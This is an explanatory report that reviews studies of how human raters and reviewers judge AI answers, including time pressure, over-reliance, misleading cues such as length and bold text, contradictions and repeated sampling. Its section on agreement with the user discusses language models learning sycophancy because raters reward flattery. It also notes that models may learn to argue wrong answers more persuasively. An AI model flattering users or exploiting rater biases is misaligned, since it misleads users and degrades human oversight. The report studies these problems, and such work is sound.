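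Time pressure does not seem to strengthen every misleading cue. People tend to believe statements they have come across before, and three experiments in *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021) found that time pressure did not increase this tendency, although the researchers had expected it to. In the study by Sultan and colleagues, familiarity was by far the strongest influence on whether people said "true", but its influence was slightly weaker under the deadline. Giving reviewers more time would therefore not be enough to stop them trusting an answer because it sounds familiar.

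### When an AI's advice is on the screen

A reviewer who sees an AI's recommendation can save time by agreeing with it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) studied how a timer affects the temptation to do so. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they had to use a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules to work out the best of several medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but weaker one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with a short explanation.

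In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that recommended at most 60 seconds per alien. Nothing happened when the 60 seconds ran out, except that the numbers turned red and went negative. The best medicine earned a full point and the weaker one half a point. Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or only second best. Some participants saw the advice at once, while others had to answer first and could then revise:

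| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

People without help lost 15 points when they hurried. Those who saw the AI's advice first lost only three, but they copied far more of its mistakes. The advice was flawed in about 40% of puzzles, so an 18-point rise in over-reliance means about seven more copied mistakes in every 100 puzzles. Most of this doesn't show in the score because half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point, and because agreeing with the AI usually helped. If the AI were wrong more often, the same behaviour would lower scores more.

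Some people were consistently more prone to over-reliance than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they copied flawed AI advice. Under time pressure, the half that over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. The other half beat people without AI but did no better than the AI alone, so their review did not measurably improve its answers. Splitting people by their mistakes almost guarantees some difference in scores, but the pattern also held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. Personality questionnaires could not reliably predict who would over-rely.

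The over-reliers did better when they had to answer before seeing the advice. In a group that received the different kinds of help at random, they scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when the advice came first. The rest did about equally well either way, and were faster with the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of part of the sample, so the 15-point difference is a rough guide. Across the whole group, puzzles took 66 seconds when people had to answer first and 43 seconds when they saw the advice at once.

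An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, suggests that hurrying can become a habit. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked with a timer, they stayed fast without one. If raters react the same way, relaxing a project's time limits may not lead to more careful work straight away.

Reviewers may not notice that a deadline is affecting them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment on AI advice in pathology. Under time pressure, average reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. The rise in reliance is small, and these are simple averages from 280 judgments in each condition. Still, the results give no reason to expect hurried reviewers to flag their own doubtful verdicts.

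The effect of a deadline also depends on which step it cuts short. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which people answered first, then saw an AI's advice and could revise. Giving people less time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on it less, presumably because they kept their first answers.

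### Few experiments time the checking of chatbot answers

Very few experiments up to late 2026 have varied how long people may spend checking a language model's answer. For *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) looked for studies that vary how much time people have to think or learn with AI. They found so few that most of the combinations they wanted to compare had no recent study.

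Their experiment is among the closest to this question, although it tested writing. The 393 participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer over polluted water. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, others only in the last third of the time, and others not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents.

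With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for those without it. With 30 minutes, those with the chatbot scored lower, at 4.7 compared with 5.8. Neither difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but there was a significant overall pattern in which the chatbot's effect depended on the time available.

The tests that followed the essay are more relevant to reviewing. Participants judged from memory whether eight statements about the documents were right. Without a chatbot, they got 50% correct after 10 minutes with the documents and 58% after 30. With the chatbot throughout, they got 50% and 59%. More time therefore improved both groups' accuracy on facts by about the same amount, but it helped less with judging sources. After 30 minutes, people with constant access to the chatbot correctly rated the trustworthiness of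 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without it. A reviewer who reads a chatbot's summary instead of the source may lose some of the benefit of a longer time limit.

Records of how long people choose to take cannot replace experiments that impose time limits. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose between two options before seeing an AI's suggestion. They were right 65.4% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 64.6% when they took more than 20. The researchers had expected the fast answers to be careless. But people set their own pace and may have spent longer on the cases they found hard, so the similar scores don't show that forcing everyone to answer in two seconds would leave accuracy unharmed.

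### What a deadline damages

A deadline first reduces how much a reviewer looks for errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, expresses the limit on proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review of one output takes, and C is the reviewer time available. A reviewer with 400 minutes a day and 100 outputs has four minutes for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviewer must leave 60 outputs unread or cut every review short.

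*Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

This could have happened even if the examiners kept the same standards. An examiner needs a reason to refuse a patent, such as an earlier invention of the same thing, and someone who searches less finds fewer reasons. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts any output in which they have found no fault would wrongly accept more outputs if they searched less.

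Time pressure also impairs comparison. People in the headline experiments had nothing to search for, yet they still became worse at telling true from false when hurried. There is weaker evidence that time pressure changes the threshold. Sultan and colleagues, who measured it most directly, found almost no change. An AI's recommendation changes the situation because agreeing with it is a quick way to finish.

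For a quick check, the easiest remedy is to reduce how much the reviewer has to search. The most valid cue should come first and appear in the same place every time, as in the second experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and Love. If the rule is to count warning signs, coloured marks will probably work better than sentences. If the evidence is a passage in a long document, showing the reviewer that passage could save more time than shortening the list of questions.

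Designers also have to decide how to record a check that is unfinished when time runs out. If it counts as acceptance, every lost minute of search raises the false acceptance rate. A "could not check" label would avoid this and keep guesses out of the data that train a reward model. Raters would need to be paid the same for using it, or they would have a reason to guess.

Withholding an AI verdict until the reviewer has answered seems most worthwhile for hard items and for reviewers who have already accepted flawed advice. A project can find those reviewers by mixing outputs with known errors into their work. It can also use these outputs to test a new check under the real time limit, to measure the slips that a computer simulation leaves out.

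## Which cues do raters follow when nobody tells them what to look for?

Raters who have no time to search can still see at a glance how long an answer is, how sure it sounds and how much bold text it has. Many studies measure how strongly such features sway raters, because researchers can work that out from the ratings. Far fewer measure how often the features go with right answers, since that requires checking the answers.

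*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared the errors in 900 texts with the overall scores people gave them. The texts included news summaries and how-to guides, and most came from AI models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored each text from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's own material, which take longer to check, lowered it much less.

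### Assertive tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked errors without knowing about the instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of texts marked as factually wrong were:

| Style | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
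|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every text the crowdworkers marked was faulty, they detected at most 57% of the faulty cautious texts, 21% of the faulty normal ones and 9% of the faulty assertive ones.

The figures come from about 60 texts for each style, so the higher error rate of the assertive texts could be due to chance. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The safer conclusion is that an assertive tone was not a sign of accuracy, although the crowdworkers treated it as one.

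Tone can't explain all the missed errors, because the crowdworkers also missed most of the errors in the normal texts. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of texts and typically more than £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, they had to look for seven kinds of error in both texts.

A bad first impression also affected unrelated judgments. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request from the one shown. The mismatch made these texts irrelevant but didn't affect whether they were true. Crowdworkers still marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, probably because they had decided the text was bad and then found faults to match.

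### Length

Early evidence that raters prefer longer answers comes from the data used to train reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one. This was true for 55.7% of the choices that human raters made between answers to general questions. It was true for 59.6% of the choices in a set of technical questions, where the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes from website users. Random guessing would pick the longer answer 50% of the time, so length had only a modest influence on these choices. Reward models trained on the data relied on length much more heavily.

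Longer answers still tended to win in late 2026. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, and visitors compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Part of this may reflect real quality, since some of the chatbots gave very short answers. For example, the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a median answer of just 61 tokens (roughly 45 words).

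Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found a smaller effect of length in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation had 8.3% higher odds of winning, after the researchers accounted for which models wrote the answers and for other features of style. The advantage was 44.6% when both answers were fairly short and 6.3% when both were long. This pattern is consistent with people wanting a complete answer and caring less about length once they have one.

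None of these three studies checked whether the longer answer in each pair was more often right. In principle, length is a better cue to completeness than to accuracy, because a longer answer is more likely to include what the user needs, but every added claim is another chance to be wrong. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a four-sentence answer is free of errors 81% of the time and a twelve-sentence answer only 54% of the time.

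### Fluency and formatting

Fluency is now nearly useless as a cue because almost every output is fluent. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found language errors in only about 1% of texts, even though the models dated from 2023 or earlier. Bad grammar may still be a warning sign, but a reviewer will seldom see it. Bulian and colleagues' ranking of climate answers also showed that the model with the best style can be among the less accurate.

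People still seem to expect false answers to look bad. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a chatbot. About two-thirds of the chatbot users said they had come across some, and 58% of that group gave poor content quality as the main sign. That phrase can cover plain mistakes as well as bad writing. The survey also can't show how many well-written hallucinations respondents missed, because they could only report the ones they noticed.

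Bold text has a small but consistent effect. In the French votes, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% better odds of winning, after adjusting for length and other features. In an otherwise even contest, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. Headers had a smaller effect, and the effect of lists was too small to distinguish from zero. These features usually appear together in long answers, so the separate figures are rough.

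Bold text had a much weaker effect in longer conversations. It improved the odds by 15.8% when people voted after a single question but only 3.1% when they had asked at least one more. A varied vocabulary, which people can notice only by reading, mattered almost equally in both cases. Perhaps people who continue a conversation read more closely and depend less on what stands out. But Zilinskas and colleagues warn that users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

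### Rankings that adjust for style

Public rankings of models rest on the same kind of votes, and some now correct for style. Arena.ai, one of the best-known, has shown its style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The method extends the formula that reward models use. If r(A) and r(B) are the strengths of two models, the predicted probability that A's answer wins is:

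1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + γd))

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and γ is the weight voters seem to give it. The full version has a similar term for each formatting feature. In the second round of RSI Arena, γ for length was 0.39, so an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 60% of votes between two equally strong models. In the first round, it was 0.17 and could not be distinguished from zero.

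The adjustment can greatly change a ranking. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

If style only biased raters, adjusting for it should bring a ranking closer to tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all the style features. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within chance, and the 38 models did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, but there is no sign that the adjustment helped. Stronger models may format their answers more, in which case the adjustment removes useful information along with any bias. To find out whether formatting itself sways raters or just accompanies better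 answers, researchers would need to vary an answer's formatting while keeping its content the same. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known case that raters reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of human preferences, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as friendliness and truthfulness. They estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer. No feature changed it by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some checks. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

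Sharma and colleagues then tested whether raters could resist a well-written falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, they showed crowdworkers one answer that corrected the user and one that agreed, without letting them look anything up. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by using the most convincing of 4,096 attempts as each agreeing answer. As far as anyone knew, the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the result is better evidence about persuasive writing than about flattery.

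Agreement isn't always a fault, since a user who is right deserves a yes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers, who are at Meta, had an AI model grade how far each answer agreed with the user in HH-RLHF and two other collections. On test items, the grader matched human judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

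| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak. Excluding the many ties, they preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of the effect in HH-RLHF comes from cases where agreeing was reasonable. This narrows the claim by Sharma and colleagues, who used the same collection but did not separate valid claims from invalid ones.

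Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters favoured agreement most when they had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. These voters are ordinary users judging replies to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF used crowdworkers playing the part of a user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The differences between the columns may therefore depend on whether raters have a personal stake in the answer, although the collections also differ in their questions and instructions.

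Only Chatbot Arena comes close to measuring agreement with the rater's own view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. A project can reduce the risk of raters favoring answers that agree with them by having someone other than the person who asked the question rate the answer.

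### The presence of an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation helps people recognise a right answer. Their 301 participants saw questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most participants knew little about the topics.

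The researchers measured how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

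In a second experiment, participants saw an explanation of typically 64 to 115 words for some questions, and for others only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Explanations therefore raised trust in right and wrong answers alike, much as an assertive tone does.

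The models are now old, but a more recent experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy on a different task. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. When they could read its explanation of an earlier answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

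### How far raters agree with each other

Developers often use agreement between raters as a sign of quality, because they can measure it without knowing the right answers. The usual statistics allow for agreement by luck:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Hosking and colleagues used an agreement score called AC1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The score was highest for refusals, at 0.94, and lowest for factual errors, at 0.64.

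They call these scores good, but the 0.64 for factual errors doesn't show that the crowdworkers found the same errors. AC1 corrects only slightly for chance agreement when one label is rare. Two raters who each marked a random 10% of texts as wrong would agree on 82% of the texts, almost always because neither marked anything, and their AC1 would be 0.78.

Real agreement also doesn't show that raters are right. The raters in the study by Jain and colleagues often made the same mistakes. If all raters follow the same misleading cue, they will agree more often but judge less accurately.

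### Guessing whether an AI wrote a text

Research on how people judge authorship, rather than correctness, shows that different people can rely on the same wrong cues. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions such as dating or job profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

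The raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than if they had guessed at random, but with so many judgments, their agreement was clearly above chance. Their agreement score, a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.07, which means that two raters gave the same verdict about 53.5% of the time instead of 50%.

Some of the shared cues were valid. Participants suspected AI when a text was repetitive or made no sense, and AI texts did have these faults more often. Other cues misled participants. Texts with grammatical problems were 15% less likely to come from an AI, yet participants were 5% more likely to attribute them to one. Participants also took long words as a sign of AI, although humans had written most of the texts containing them. First-person pronouns and mentions of family made a text seem human but had no clear relation to who wrote it.

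Jakesch and colleagues also asked other crowdworkers whether each text was repetitive or nonsensical. Labeling a text as AI-written if at least one in three of them said yes was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people asked who wrote it. Combining several people's answers explains little of that gain, because a majority vote of three independent people who are each right 51.7% of the time would be right only about 52.5% of the time. The crowdworkers could see the valid cues, but the people asked who wrote each text also relied on misleading ones.

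When the researchers selected AI texts that had the features people associate with human writing, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written. Newer models probably have different faults from those of 2023, so the particular cues matter less than the finding that people can agree on cues that mislead them.

Rating projects may benefit from asking about specific features before asking for an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked a text for a list of errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. This makes a score easier to understand, though it can't correct for errors the rater missed.

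### Shortcuts that end up in the data

People who write training examples also take shortcuts, which can affect the models trained on those examples. In *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022), 73 crowdworkers wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages. The researchers recorded signs of low effort, such as working very fast, copying phrases from the passage or always typing the correct option first. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

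Crowdworkers were told to write questions that nobody could answer without the passage. But a model that had no access to the passages got 42% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Models with partial information generally did better on questions from the crowdworkers who took the most shortcuts.

Malaviya and colleagues then trained a model on questions from the third of crowdworkers who showed the most signs of low effort overall. It answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on questions from randomly chosen crowdworkers. Selecting crowdworkers by a single sign gave a similar gap of about three points for most signs, but always typing the correct option first made little difference and repeated wording made none.

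This was a writing task, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings. Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge Gigerenzer's argument that heuristics can be accurate. He means heuristics that help a person reach the right answer with less information, but many of the crowdworkers' shortcuts only helped them finish sooner. Raters who work against a timer or for a flat fee per task have the same reason to take shortcuts.

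### Are raters foolish to use these cues?

Raters have some good reasons to trust length, formatting and a confident tone. In ordinary writing, people who know a subject can usually say more about it, and more clearly. Raters also broadly favour the more capable AI models. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between visitors' ratings of the chatbots and their progress on tests of ability. The chatbot with the best score on a mathematics competition came only eighth of ten with visitors, but raters who attended only to irrelevant features could not have produced a correlation that high.

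According to the idea of ecological rationality, how well a cue works depends on where it is used. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and always uses bold text, while model B is right 60% of the time and never does. If their errors are independent, only A is right in 36% of comparisons and only B is right in 6%. When only one answer is right, it is the one with bold text in 36 of 42 cases, so the cue's validity is 86%. But the cue doesn't help a reviewer who sees only model A's answers, because they all have bold text, whether right or wrong.

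Most reviewers outside training check the output of one system, whose errors are in the same style as everything else it writes. Relying on style worked when they compared authors or models, but here it makes them trust every answer more, including the wrong ones.

Stated certainty can also become a more reliable cue if models express it more accurately. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and that more than "I am not sure", but the models' ordinary wording did not reflect how likely they were to be right. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not become better at answering the questions themselves, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one. But a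 reviewer who only has to accept or reject an answer mostly needs to recognise when it is doubtful.

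## Do contradictions reveal wrong answers?

If two statements in an answer cannot both be true, at least one of them is false. A reviewer can work this out without knowing the subject or looking anything up, which makes a contradiction a more promising cue than length or tone. Reviewers can look for contradictions in three places:

- within one answer, where two sentences may conflict
- between repeated answers, if the model gets the same question more than once
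- between the answer and something the reviewer already knows

None of these checks compares the answer directly with the world. *Moving LLM evaluation forward* (2025), an article that applies research on human judgment to language models, uses the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's distinction between coherence and correspondence. Statements are coherent if they fit together logically, and they correspond if they match reality. Reviewers want to know whether an answer corresponds to reality, but in a hurry they can often check only whether it is coherent.

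An answer can be false without contradicting itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used an answer claiming that everyone is born with fingerprints, that these form between the tenth and sixteenth weeks of pregnancy, and that even identical twins have different ones. These claims don't contradict each other, but the first is false because a rare genetic condition leaves some people without fingerprints.

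Models sometimes reach the right conclusion through invalid reasoning, so a contradiction proves that the text contains an error but not that its main answer is wrong. A reviewer who has to vouch for every sentence can reject the output at once, while one who judges only the main answer has a reason to check further.

### An experiment with explanations and contradictions

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 US adults through Prolific. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. To find questions that people would need help with, the researchers tested 32 on a separate group of 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right.

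Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The responses varied in three ways: the answer was right or wrong, it came with or without an explanation of roughly 100 words, and with or without links to three sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so half the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they never learned which answers were right. They were told that Theta could make mistakes, but not how often.

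The researchers then counted how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. When the response had no sources, the results were:

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, much as they did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Participants' accuracy was about 45% without explanations and 48% with them, and they would have done better by accepting every answer. Sources, by contrast, reduced agreement with wrong answers.

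Kim and colleagues did not plant any contradictions, but three of ChatGPT's explanations for wrong answers contained one. In the first, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of them in Brazil. In the second, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, it wrote that the platypus is the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs too.

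Across responses with and without sources, participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. On average, they agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the extra trust that an explanation creates.

It is unclear how many participants overlooked the contradictions and how many noticed them but accepted the answer anyway. The one about Brazil is easy to miss because the reader has to divide one number by the other to see it. The comparison also rests on only three questions, and participants may have doubted those answers for other reasons.

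In all three cases, a supporting detail conflicted with the main answer. Kim and colleagues looked for contradictions by comparing every pair of statements in a response, which takes 45 comparisons for ten statements. A reviewer could compare only the main answer with each of the other nine, which would have been enough to find all three contradictions.

### What does it mean to find no contradiction?

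In this experiment's materials, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. Every explanation with a contradiction therefore supported a wrong answer, but contradictions were rare. Of the 21 explanations without one, 9 supported wrong answers, so a reviewer who finds no contradiction can lower the estimated chance of error only from 50% to about 43%.

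The same calculation works for other base rates. If b is the base rate of wrong answers, c is the share of them that contain a contradiction, and right answers never contain one, the chance of error after finding none is:

b(1 − c) / (1 − bc)

When c is 25%, finding no contradiction lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 16%, or from 5% to 3.8%. A reviewer who treats consistent answers as verified will accept most of the wrong answers.

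Twenty-four explanations are far too few to measure the cue precisely. The 95% interval for c runs from about 5% to 57%, so the 43% could be as low as 30% or as high as 49%, even assuming that right answers never contradict themselves. The difference between right and wrong answers could also be due to chance. If three contradictions fell at random among the 24 explanations, all three would be in explanations of wrong answers about 11% of the time.

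Kim and colleagues' method of producing wrong answers may also have made contradictions more common. They told ChatGPT which answer to defend, and in all three contradictory explanations, the details pointed to the right answer. When a model makes a mistake by itself, it may also get the details wrong in a way that supports its answer. The researchers found the responses similar to those ChatGPT gave when they simply asked the question, but they did not compare how often the two kinds contained contradictions. Training on human ratings could also make contradictions rarer if models learn to argue more consistently for wrong answers.

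In this small set, contradictions could have helped participants much more than they did. Participants rejected 16.7% of wrong answers with consistent explanations and 30.3% of those with contradictory ones. Because only a quarter of the wrong answers had contradictory explanations, this difference raised the overall detection rate by about three points, to 20%. If participants had noticed and acted on every contradiction, they would have detected about 38% of wrong answers, with no extra false rejections.

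### When right answers contain contradictions

A follow-up experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when right answers contradict themselves as often as wrong ones. The researchers gave each of 604 people eight of the same 12 questions. Every response included an explanation but no sources. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction; the researchers had added most of these on purpose.

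| | Consistent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Answered correctly | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.24 | 4.68 |
| Time per question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

Contradictions made people more sceptical without making them more accurate. They spent 20 more seconds on contradictory responses and rejected more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

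For example, two responses addressed whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. The right answer is 7. The right response began with 7 seconds but contradicted itself by later mentioning 30. The wrong response also contradicted itself, with the same numbers in the opposite order. A reader who doesn't know the answer can tell only that one of the numbers must be wrong.

Chen and colleagues also had some participants first watch a short video that presented language models as machines. Those participants accepted only 57% of the contradictory responses. A brief message may therefore make reviewers more alert to contradictions, but they would still have to work out which statement to believe.

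The researchers fixed the cue's validity at 50%, so this experiment does not show that contradictions are worthless in practice. The cue's validity in real outputs depends on the base rate and on how often right answers contain contradictions. When there is time, looking up the disputed detail is safer than rejecting the answer outright.

### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a question has only one right answer and a model says "Germany" once and "the United Kingdom" the next time, at least one answer is wrong. Most differences are harmless, however. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) examined 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses to the same or closely related questions and found that the most common difference was in wording. A reviewer comparing two responses should therefore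 start with their main answers.

Lee and colleagues then asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three AI-written passages, and took a short reading test that included the same question. The passages named either the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as right, or Germany. The table shows how many people switched to the passages' answer, or to the majority answer when three passages disagreed:

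| Passages | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

Of the 16 people who began with the right answer and then read two or three passages that all gave the wrong one, 15 switched. Some may have repeated the passages' answer without believing it, because the final question was part of a reading test. Still, agreement between the passages did not protect people from the wrong answer.

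When the passages disagreed, about 30% of participants did not switch to the majority answer. Several said the conflict had made them read more carefully or reconsider. Others counted how many passages gave each answer, including one who trusted "Germany" because two of the three passages named it. This kind of tallying works only if the model is right more often than wrong on that question.

Two conflicting passages seemed to help more than three. Lee and colleagues found that conflict between two passages improved reading test scores after adjusting for how many passages were right, while conflict between three had no significant effect. With two, people had no majority to follow and less to read. The evidence is weak, because unadjusted scores were similar with and without a conflict and the experiment used only one question. The researchers recommend showing two responses from less accurate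 models, but only one when a model is right more than 90% of the time.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025), five people answered the question "Who invented the lightbulb?" using interfaces that could show ten responses at once. Some took agreement among the responses as a sign of accuracy. But the popular answer, Thomas Edison, leaves out earlier inventors, and a model could repeat that simplification ten times.

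Repetition can raise people's confidence without improving their answers. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try the same questions again, using follow-up prompts such as "Are you sure?" People gave the same answer the second time in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

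Software can make the same comparison across more answers than a person has time to read. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, generates several more answers and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. Another method, semantic entropy, puts answers with the same meaning into groups and measures how spread out they are. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is:

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

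If ten answers all have the same meaning, their entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten have different meanings, it is 2.3. Some systems use this kind of agreement to calculate a confidence score.

### Errors that a model repeats

Comparing repeated answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It always gets 70 right, always gets 10 wrong, and answers the other 20 at random. A single answer is wrong 20% of the time. If a reviewer asks each question twice and accepts only matching answers, about 90 answers remain, of which about 15, or 17%, are wrong. Asking many more times would remove nearly all the random errors, but the 10 repeated errors would remain among about 80 accepted answers, so the error rate would not fall below 12.5%.

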